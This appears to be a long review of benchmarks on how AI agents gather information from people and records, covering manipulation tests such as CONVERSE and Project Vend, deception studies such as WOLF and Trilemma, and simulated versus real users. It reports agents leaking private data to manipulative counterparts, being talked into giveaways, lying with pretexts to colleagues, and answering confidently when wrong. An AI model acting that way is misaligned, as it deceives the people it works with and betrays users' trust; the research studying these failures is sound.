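| Model | Correct answers | Questions she couldn't answer, per task |
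|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 1.61 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.0% | 1.53 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 30.0% | 0.29 |

(The paper's text gives Sonnet 4.5 88.3% instead of 90.3%.)

These scores are high for models from 2025, some of which asked almost nothing in other tests. The insurer's written guidelines probably explain part of the difference, because they set out what each decision depends on. An assistant can use them to work out what to ask, much as OntoAgent brought up visual style because it was on its checklist.

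The number of unanswerable questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of its interviewing skill, since asking nothing earns the best possible score of zero. GPT OSS 120B had a low count but got only 30% of the tasks right, partly because it failed to complete 24% of its runs. High counts are more informative because they can suggest that the assistant hasn't understood the job. In tasks about which insurance products to recommend, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano mentioned products that the insurer doesn't sell 58% to 66% of the time, and some of their questions to the underwriter were about details that mattered only for those products.

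Even the best models were inconsistent. The success rates of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 fell by up to 20% when the models had to get the same task right on all of several attempts.

### When the other person misleads

The simulated people discussed so far have all told the truth. But any channel through which an agent gets answers can also be used to manipulate it. An agent that works with people who might mislead it needs to resist pressure, detect falsehoods, and keep questioning someone until it learns the truth.

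Take the colleague who says that the compliance department forbids downloads from the stock site. If he's wrong, an agent that can withstand pressure won't remove the download button just because he keeps insisting. One that can detect a falsehood might notice that the rule he cites lapsed three years ago. One that can question him would ask who issued the rule, when, and what it covers, until he admits that it applies only to customers' personal data.

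Researchers have tested fairly often whether agents withstand pressure, and sometimes whether they detect lies. They have hardly tested whether an AI system can get the truth from a dishonest person by questioning them.

### Withstanding pressure

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests how AI assistants deal with manipulative service providers. The assistant can read its user's emails, calendar and financial records. It plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with the help of the provider's agent, which may try to extract private information or get the assistant to do something the user wouldn't want. The agent never says anything obviously out of place. In one case, a couple want to schedule property viewings around their appointments, and the estate agent's system suggests cancelling their fertility consultation and marriage counselling to reduce the stress of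 house-hunting.

The test has 611 attempts to extract information and 253 attempts to cause unwanted actions, mostly upselling. The results below are for travel planning. The last column shows how much of the plan the assistant completed while the provider was trying to cause an unwanted action.

| Assistant | Private information leaked | Unwanted action succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
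| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 79% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable assistants leak more. The table broadly supports this for private information, perhaps because an assistant that does less of the task also reveals less. Haiku 3.5, for example, resisted nearly everything but left more than a third of the plan undone. An assistant can resist unwanted actions and still be useful, though, since Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 and gave in far less often.

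In these leaks, the other agent elicits information from the assistant, which gives too much away. For example, a home buyer's assistant may properly say that the buyer needs a guest room for family visits. When the provider asks for "specific guest accommodation details", the assistant reveals that the buyer's parents come every month from Vancouver. The requests typically came two or three turns into the conversation, once the two agents were cooperating, and often used phrases such as "standard protocol".

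The assistants rarely checked whether the provider needed what it asked for. But they had no trusted source to check against, so they could only refuse, give a vaguer answer or ask the provider to justify the request. Some of the upselling is also hard to tell from ordinary selling. In one attack, the provider recommends a house for 825,000 Canadian dollars to a buyer whose limit is 850,000, along with a management service and luxury travel. GPT-5 fell for upselling in about half to two thirds of cases, depending on the domain, but a human assistant might have accepted some of those offers too.

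The best-known field case is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025 with instructions to make a profit. Staff used the workplace chat to talk the first version, Claude Sonnet 3.7, into giving them discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering an employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. Claude agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

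Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. They had better tools and a manager, a second Claude agent titled chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The manager contributed little to these reductions, because it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. One of the most effective changes was requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so the figures overstate how much harder the shopkeeper had become to persuade.

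The shopkeeper was still easy to fool in other ways. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee said that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and the shopkeeper accepted this without evidence, though it could easily have asked who had voted. It ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic's staff enjoy breaking AI systems and are not typical customers, but Wall Street Journal reporters also got free goods when Anthropic let them try the shop.

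### Detecting a falsehood

In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played 100 eight-player games of Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to survive while the other players debate and vote on whom to expel. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the others recorded whether they thought it was. *WOLF* reports a precision of 72% and a recall of 48%, so players were usually right when they suspected a lie, but they missed about half of the lies.

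The precision sounds better than it is because speakers had marked 72% of the judged statements behind these figures as deceptive. A player who called every statement a lie would also have had a precision of 72% and missed no lies. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how common lies are, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The players scored between 0.55 and 0.58.

The labels are doubtful as well. Ordinary villagers have little reason to lie, yet they marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, compared with 76% for the werewolves, apparently because they counted hedging and cautious omissions. The abstract and the tables also give different totals for the statements studied, and the paper doesn't name the models. Its most useful result is that suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% during a game while suspicion of villagers stayed flat. A longer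 conversation may therefore help expose liars, although the werewolves still won 70 of the 100 games.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, November 2026) studied a more ordinary kind of deception with newer models. Four employees of a simulated company let their personal agents decide who will work on which task. Alice and Carol, both data scientists, each privately refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents have read this in private messages and have instructions not to reveal such things. The agent of Dan, the product manager, keeps asking everyone for their reasons.

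Nobody told the agents to lie, but 107 of the 135 that tried to avoid Bob either gave a false reason or presented a true but minor consideration as their real reason. (These agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download.) Typically, they claimed that Alice was especially well suited to the other task, although she had told a friend that she was badly unprepared for it.

Other agents often became suspicious. For 82 runs with strict confidentiality instructions, Taraz et al. had a language model search each agent's reasoning and messages for moments when the agent stopped believing a colleague. It found 187 such moments in 60 of the runs. The agents shared 62% of these doubts publicly in the company chat, raised 18% only with their own employee and kept 20% to themselves.

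In one run, Carol's agent suspected that Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling problem, and replied by listing the hours when Alice was free. In another, it privately called Alice's reason "a bit of a smokescreen" but didn't confront her. Because the doubt appears only in the agent's reasoning, someone reading just the messages could easily mistake its silence for trust.

The judge recorded what an agent believed, not whether it was right, so some of the 187 doubts may have been mistaken. About half concerned misreports of earlier discussions, such as claiming that a division of work had been agreed when it hadn't. Only 32 concerned pretexts or selective accounts, even though misdirection was the most common form of deception in largely the same runs. This suggests that agents notice deception more readily when they can check a claim against the chat history than when a true statement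 hides the real reason.

Agents also had trouble working out the real reason unless the person they represented had the same one. Alice's and Carol's agents often guessed that the other woman was avoiding Bob too, but Bob's agent seldom guessed that the women were avoiding him. In 38 runs where neither woman's agent had given the reason away, Bob's agent explicitly considered that possibility in eight and dismissed it in six of those. In one case, it looked through Bob's messages, found them friendly and dropped the idea.

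### Questioning someone until the truth comes out

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a way to detect lies by language models. After a suspected lie, the questioner asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a simple statistical classifier judges from the answers whether it lied. The classifier was trained on GPT-3.5 and also worked on other models. However, it relies on patterns in language models' answers that may not appear in people's, and it doesn't uncover the truth behind the lie.

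*RogueAI* (2026) comes closer to an interrogation. In this detective game, a human player has a limited number of turns to question two AI agents and work out which one has instructions to deceive. Because a human asks the questions, the game doesn't test how well an AI agent can interview an evasive client.

The closest thing to a test with an AI questioner is in *Trilemma*, where Dan's agent is instructed to ask anyone who refuses a task for "the actual obstacle". Its instructions were the same each time, but how often the agents it questioned told the truth depended heavily on what they had been told about confidentiality. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% revealed that the problem was working with Bob, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a strict one.

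Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that revealed the reason. Repeated demands for honesty weren't enough by themselves. The agents gave in when the process forced a decision, for example when Dan proposed a coin flip, when the deadline was close, or when a colleague asked a direct yes-or-no question. Dan's list of possible obstacles, which included "a colleague", also helped. Of 14 agents that had seen the list, 10 treated it as permission to name that category. Offering options may work on reluctant people, not only on clients who don't know what they want.

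In a further experiment, Bob could expose an excuse by offering another time. A colleague asked Alice for help at four o'clock, the only time when Bob could hold his first meeting. When Alice had a reason to avoid Bob, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting for her, accepted the request and then cited it as a fixed commitment in eight runs out of ten. Without such a reason, agents nearly always asked the colleague for another time or declined four o'clock. If Bob offered a later slot, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped blaming the schedule and said that the task was "a hard assignment constraint". Bob could then tell that the scheduling conflict wasn't the real obstacle, but he didn't learn what the obstacle was.

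None of this measures how well an AI system can interview a liar. Dan's agent had instructions to press for reasons, and the same model played both sides of each conversation. The 38 agents included only those that had given in, so they don't show how often the same pressure failed. A proper test would give a simulated client something to hide and a motive for hiding it, include some evidence that contradicts her story, and check whether the interviewer's final account is true.

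Such a test would also have to include secrets that the interviewer should leave alone. In some runs, Dan's agent guessed that both women were avoiding Bob. In one of these, the agent decided not to ask about it, because "that risks flushing out interpersonal stuff in a channel with Bob present". A test that rewarded agents for every hidden fact they uncovered would count that decision as a failure.

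## Finding the facts that matter in records of conversations

Sometimes an AI agent has only records to work from and nobody to question. For example, a manager may want to know why a customer backed out of a purchase, when all that remains is a database entry, some support tickets and a few thousand recorded calls. The agent has to find the one remark that matters and decide whether to believe it over the records that contradict it.

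Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues tested this in September (*Era by Eon*, 2026). Their software generates a fictional company and serves its data through simulated versions of Salesforce (sales records), Zendesk (support tickets), Gong (recorded calls) and other business systems. The company in their results has 250 customers, 2,500 deals, 3,000 tickets and 3,506 calls.

One of these customers planned to buy an add-on but didn't. In the sales database, the salesperson picked "Timing revisit next year" from a fixed list of reasons. But on a recorded call, someone at the customer says the board cancelled the purchase because of an outage. That outage also prompted the last urgent ticket the customer opened before the deal closed. The agent has to report the cause, the ticket, and the difference in value between the lost sale and the customer's renewal, and the run fails if any of the three is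 wrong.

A program builds each question without using a language model. It picks a suitable customer, adds the remark to the end of one call, and computes the answer. This method keeps model errors out of the answer key but makes the remark stand out more than real remarks usually do, because nothing earlier in the call leads up to it. In another question, about a promised discount, none of the customer's 23 calls mentioned a credit until the program added the remark, so searching for that word should find it immediately.

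The test has eight question templates. Each of the six models ran in two harnesses, one of which let it run Python code. The 12 resulting agents tried every question three times each.

| Question | What the agent has to discover | Correct runs, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left the customer's company? | A remark on a call says that a regular participant left | 21 |
| Why did the customer drop the add-on? | A remark on a call blames an outage | 13 |
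| What was a lost deal waiting for? | A remark on a call points to a planned feature | 10 |
| What discount is the customer owed? | A salesperson promised one on a call, but the contract shows 0% | 10 |
| How much does a salesperson expect to sell? | An old report shows results from which the agent can infer the method | 12 |
| Which of two amounts for one deal is in the forecast? | A field in one sales system names the other as the authority | 7 |
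| Which renewal offer did the customer sign? | Only one offer was still valid on the signing day | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most planned work? | One of two project lists is no longer updated | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 18 correct runs out of 24 in the harness without code and 15 in the other. GPT-6 Astra had 13 and 12, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 6 in each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V3.2 had no more than 2 in either. With so few runs, all on one company, the best agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

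The gap between Fable and Sonnet is still striking because they tied on an easier test about the same company. In that test, the question or a company document stated every rule they needed, and both models answered 25 of 27 questions correctly using code. Code also raised GPT-6 Astra's score on those questions from 8 to 24, but it didn't help with the hidden facts, where a script can read 3,000 tickets quickly but can't determine on its own which ones matter.

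### Why similar records were hardest

In the harness without code, Fable 5.1 failed only the questions about the signed offer and the engineer's workload. The 12 agents got those two right once in 72 total runs.

The records in the forecast question also disagree, but one of them has a field that identifies the system to trust, and Fable found that field every time. The signed offer has no such label, so the agent has to work from dates. The customer received three offers, each listing the last day its price was valid, and the agent has to compare those days with the date of signature.

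The agents also searched less on these two questions. Fable and Astra averaged between 7 and 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the others, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues suspect that the agents stopped once they found a plausible value, but the saved results don't include the answers needed to confirm this. If so, it is the same problem Ferrari and colleagues saw in live interviews. An agent that finds the wrong offer has no obvious reason to keep looking, as it would if it had found none.

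### How much irrelevant text matters

The experiments suggest that the amount of irrelevant text matters less than how easily a model can mistake it for something relevant. Thousands of irrelevant calls may therefore do less harm than one might expect from live dialogue, where digressing customers lowered agents' success.

*QMFOL* (2026) uses logic problems to separate the effect of distracting content from the effect of length. Adding 20 distracting rules generally lowered accuracy, but adding 600 tokens of neutral filler barely affected Qwen3-32B, which scored 75.7% with the filler and 76.7% without it. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) mixed highly distracting passages with milder ones in long texts. Much of the total loss in performance came with the first 10% of the highly distracting passages, so removing most of them might help very little.

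Reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from being misled by irrelevant text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added irrelevant passages to questions from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the added passages reduced their accuracy as much as that of models with no reasoning mode.

There is also evidence that many models are good at ignoring information that is merely irrelevant. In November, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reported that most of the open-weight models it tested stayed accurate when a logic problem included 32 irrelevant rules. Some, including the fairly small Gemma 3 27B, made no mistakes with 128. But DeepSeek R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

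In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve a number from a text with fifty distractors. It was always right when the distractors had different labels, such as "backup code". When one distractor matched the correct sentence except for its number, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. These drops are hard to interpret because, if only the number differs, the model can't tell which sentence is correct, and guessing among the matching sentences would score 50% and 33%. The agents' failures in *Era by Eon* are more informative because the three renewal offers include the date needed to identify the right one.

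### Corrections, old versions and missing answers

People often correct a figure in one place and forget to correct it elsewhere. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) simulates 30 workplace projects and keeps every outdated message, email, slide and report, 7,140 records in all. Of its 1,613 questions, 212 are about sources that conflict, 212 are about what the records contained at a particular time, and 87 have no answer in the records.

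A separate search model picks the records that look most relevant, and the tested model receives only those. The table gives accuracy with 10 records and with 50.

| Model | Conflicting sources | Facts that changed | No answer available | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% → 55% | 33% → 56% | 66% → 72% | 53% → 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35% → 53% | 34% → 54% | 63% → 68% | 51% → 66% |
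| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 87% → 75% | 48% → 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% → 49% | 29% → 51% | 75% → 80% | 46% → 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23% → 36% | 20% → 39% | 76% → 71% | 39% → 50% |

(GPT-5.6 Luna also graded all the answers, including its own.)

Much of the difficulty is in the search. With 10 records, the search found only 41% of the evidence the questions depend on, and with 50 it found 57%. A model can't detect that a chat message corrects a slide if the search misses the message. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76% overall with 100 records, so the low scores it got on conflicts when given 10 records are weak evidence about its judgment.

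Some failures look like poor judgment. In one project, the team moved a deadline from 8 p.m. on 1 September to 6 p.m. on 2 September, and both deadlines remain in the chat. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked what the deadline had been just before the change, it gave the new one again.

A live agent should take the unanswerable questions to a person. Even with 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 28% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised most of them with 10 records but did worse with 50, perhaps because the extra records contained more plausible wrong answers.

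### Requirements from interviews and meetings

An analyst listing what stakeholders want from an interview transcript can miss a request or record one that nobody made. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) count these errors separately in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list every explicit request for automation in 12 real interviews, each about an hour long, at the cybersecurity company eSentire.

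With the best of four randomness settings, Claude found every request (100% recall), but 27% of the items it listed were invented (73% precision). These percentages are based on only 22 listed items from 12 hours of conversation, which implies about 16 real requests and 6 inventions. With the other settings, Claude missed almost no requests, but between 36% and 59% of the items it listed were invented. The researchers chose the best setting using the same interviews, so the share of invented items would probably be higher than 27% on new ones.

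In two thirds of the inventions, Claude turned a person's remark that they did something by hand into a request to automate it, although its instructions forbade this. It also misread a question that was only checking that a process was "now automated, right?" as a request to automate it.

In a second step, Sivakumar and colleagues asked Claude to suggest needs that nobody had stated. Two experts at the company judged, on average, that 75% of its 104 suggestions would save time, though they often wanted more technical detail. The researchers treat the suggestions as ideas to discuss with stakeholders, where a guess can be useful even if it would be an error in a list of requirements.

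Perfect recall is easier when the model looks only for explicit requests. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a model missed 28 of 71 requirements when extracting them from informal written specifications. Human interviewers also miss requirements and introduce their own, and *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) uses a language model to look for both errors. *RECOVER* (2024), an earlier system for turning conversations into requirements, saved effort, but people still needed to check its output.

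Meeting assistants answer narrower questions and seem to fail less often. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, August 2026) rated answers about 20 meeting transcripts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. Inventions and distortions lowered the faithfulness score, and omissions lowered the completeness score. GPT-5.2 scored 3 or less on at least one scale for 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 for 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini for 15.3%. These rates combine omissions with inventions. They are also higher than an ordinary user would see, because the questions came from a search for weak spots that found about 2.5 times as many failures as random questions did.

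The most common errors were overconfident paraphrases, unsupported quantities and remarks credited to the wrong speaker. The last of these could cause serious problems on the stock site, where it matters whether the client or her colleague banned downloads.

### When the call is wrong and the records are right

In *Era by Eon*, the remark on the call is true and the database is wrong, but the reverse can easily happen. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) uses 100 sales calls from *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce test of agents for sales and customer service. For each call, a model must decide whether the customer is worth pursuing or whether budget, authority to buy, need or timeline rules them out.

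The salesperson says on every call that the timeline works and on 76 calls that the price fits the budget. In 31 cases, the company's price list or installation policy shows that the assurance is false. Seven models that read only the transcript accepted it in 87% to 97% of those cases. Claude Fable 5.1 accepted it in 94% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%.

Balakavi describes this as persuasion, but a model can't detect that the price is too high without the price list. It could flag the price for someone to check, but the test gives no credit for that. Only three of the unacceptable deals came without any claim from the salesperson, too few to tell whether the models would have missed the other deals without those claims.

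When given the price list and policy, GPT-4o-mini flagged too many problems, and its share of exactly correct verdicts fell from 41% to 18%. Newer models did better in a version that asked for the facts of the order and a separate judgment on each factor. Claude Sonnet 5 got 76% right by itself and 80% when ordinary code checked the budget and timeline, while GPT-5 got 64% by itself and 81% with the code. Balakavi works for a company whose sales software uses code in this way, though checking a salesperson's promise against the price list is uncontroversial.

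### The same tasks in dialogue

CRMArena-Pro also compares how well agents do when they get a whole request at once and when a simulated user reveals it bit by bit. At a simulated company that sells to other businesses, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 54% with single requests to 35% in dialogue. At one that sells to consumers, it fell from 58% to 30%. People usually quote 58% and 35%, which takes one figure from each company.

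On tasks that involve searching text such as emails and call transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 35% on single requests and 20% in dialogue. These scores may be too low because some of the tasks are graded by word overlap with a short reference answer. Balakavi found that a correct answer worded differently can get almost no credit.

Newer models would surely do better, but nobody seems to have rerun all of CRMArena-Pro, and the 2026 journal version still gives 58% and 35%. Salesforce has newer tests in which agents talk to a simulated customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) reported scores from 64% to 84% for 16 systems, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first. *Salesforce Koa* (September 2026) reported 91% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on a different set of 97 tasks. These scores should not be compared directly with the earlier 35%. CRM-Agent-Bench is probably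 much easier than CRMArena-Pro, since GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, scored 64% on it.

The drop in dialogue suggests that skill with records doesn't guarantee skill in conversation. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues examined 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed dialogues and found that in 9 of them it never obtained all the information it needed. At eSentire, by contrast, staff trained in elicitation had already asked the questions, so Claude's perfect recall shows that it could recognise the requests they had drawn out, but not that it could have drawn them out itself.

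An agent that fails to find a fact in the records might still learn it in a live conversation. If it can't work out which of three offers a customer signed, for example, it could ask the account manager. But it would have to realise that it didn't know. When Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were asked which offer the customer had signed, they answered every time and were always wrong.

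## What changes when real people replace simulated users

Nearly all the conversation tests described so far used a language model to play the person with the information. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how much that affects the results. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test for an airline and a shop. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

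The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It fell below 63.6% with four models that researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models struggled with complicated instructions, not because they were more realistic.

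### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely a simulated user resembles people, the study averages six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 covers communication style, D2 how much information the user gives and how early, D3 questions and expressions of doubt or certainty, and D4 emotion, accusations and changes of plan. Eval measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty.

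Each of the four D scores is an average of simple counts. If a count is M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" in 49.0% of its turns and people did so in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | 100 × (1 − ECE) | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
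| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to imitate users) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 86.1 | 59.2 |

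DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulated users, with 76.0 compared with 92.7 for people. About two thirds of that gap comes from style and ratings. Style includes how often the user types a long dash, which can hardly affect the agent's work. On the parts that matter most for elicitation, DeepSeek V3.1 is closer to people than the overall score suggests.

The index also doesn't show whether a simulated user is too easy or too hard. A simulated user that hedges twice as often as real people gets the same hedging score as one that hedges half as often.

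### Early answers and polite retreats

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the real person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" to a question about the order. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and explained that it had forgotten the order number. Its conversation took three turns, while the real person's took eight. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, from May 2026, reports a similar pattern in ordinary chats, where simulated users disclosed more than real ones and were more easily satisfied.

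When users give information before they are asked, such as an account number, a test can miss that the agent would not have asked for it. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks with seven simulated users, all instructed to wait until the agent asked for information. Their most common violation was giving information too soon. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call.

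Simulated users also expressed doubt when they had little reason to. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. In one exchange about a luggage set, it wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck today". UserLM-8B, by contrast, used words of certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people. Neither habit tests whether an agent can help a user who doesn't know which order they mean.

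When the agent made a mistake, people tended to say so bluntly. In an airline task, the agent couldn't find the customer's trip from New York to Chicago, and the person kept typing "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found, a round trip between Seattle and Dallas. The evidence for this difference between people and simulated users is weaker than the examples suggest, because Zhou and colleagues counted words of frustration and changes of plan across whole conversations, not only after mistakes.

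### When the customer disagrees with the score

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers were only weakly associated with τ-bench's pass/fail results, which depend mainly on the final database (Cramér's V was 0.168, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed under τ-bench successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful.

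Neither the database check nor the customer's judgment is clearly the right measure. A strict comparison with the database can mark an acceptable solution as wrong, and it can't distinguish a completed request from one that the agent rightly refused. But a customer can't see the database, so she may leave satisfied after the agent has exchanged the wrong item. This matters particularly for agents that guess instead of asking, because the customer may not discover a wrong guess until the parcel arrives.

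### Which people

An average across people also hides large differences among them. For *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in four countries, about 40 in most groups, for 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated user. The calibration error here is the same kind of measure as in the User-Sim Index, in percentage points.

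| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

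The difference between the American groups remained after accounting for age, education and experience with AI. The researchers compared White speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, so they can't tell whether dialect itself caused it. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

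Simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks. The agent had failed these in all five simulated runs, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with these users was 39.0%. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks arises because the researchers chose tasks that had failed all five runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a few successes would be likely in any new set of runs.

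Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to judge who was at fault. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the user for 62.2%. A participant playing a customer can misread or forget her instructions, whereas a real customer knows what she wants, even if she explains it badly. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations in which people played their parts poorly, but smaller mistakes probably remain. If so, the agent may succeed somewhat more often with real customers than its 63.6% success rate suggests.

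### Whether simulated users object like real ones

Some newer models object too much when they play the user. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Language models wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with the real one. The table shows the share of replies that disputed what the assistant said or insisted on the user's position.

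| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

(The Claude figures come from about 200 conversations.)

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna, the simulated user, objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. When it endorsed a correct belief, the rates were 16% and 7%. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, refuted it.

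That habit makes Luna a poor test of whether an assistant has understood someone. A client who wanted a spreadsheet and got a PDF is objecting to the format, not to a factual error. Luna also answered 21% of challenges by saying the assistant had misread the request, often inventing something the user never mentioned. About half of those replies were ways of insisting, so Luna is somewhat more sensitive to disagreement than the table suggests.

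### Less cooperative personas

Telling overly agreeable simulated users to be difficult does not necessarily make them more realistic. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and revealed less early on, but it hedged twice as often as people. Dashes appeared in 73% of its turns, up from 59%, compared with 1.7% of people's turns. Its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

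*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, May 2026) automated the search for better personas. A program writes several personas for each task, and a language model repeatedly revises the program. The search favours versions whose conversations resemble real ones on 19 simple measures, such as words per turn, and vary as real users' conversations do. The resulting personas include instructions to leave order numbers out of the first message and to answer only one requested item at a time. In a blind test, 16 people judged these simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated user.

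The researchers then trained two versions of an agent, one on conversations with the standard simulated user and one on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the second version succeeded 36.4% of the time and the first 29.5%. The difference is 7 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 23% improvement. With roughly 120 chats per agent, a difference that size could easily be chance. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, which is more encouraging but still uncertain.

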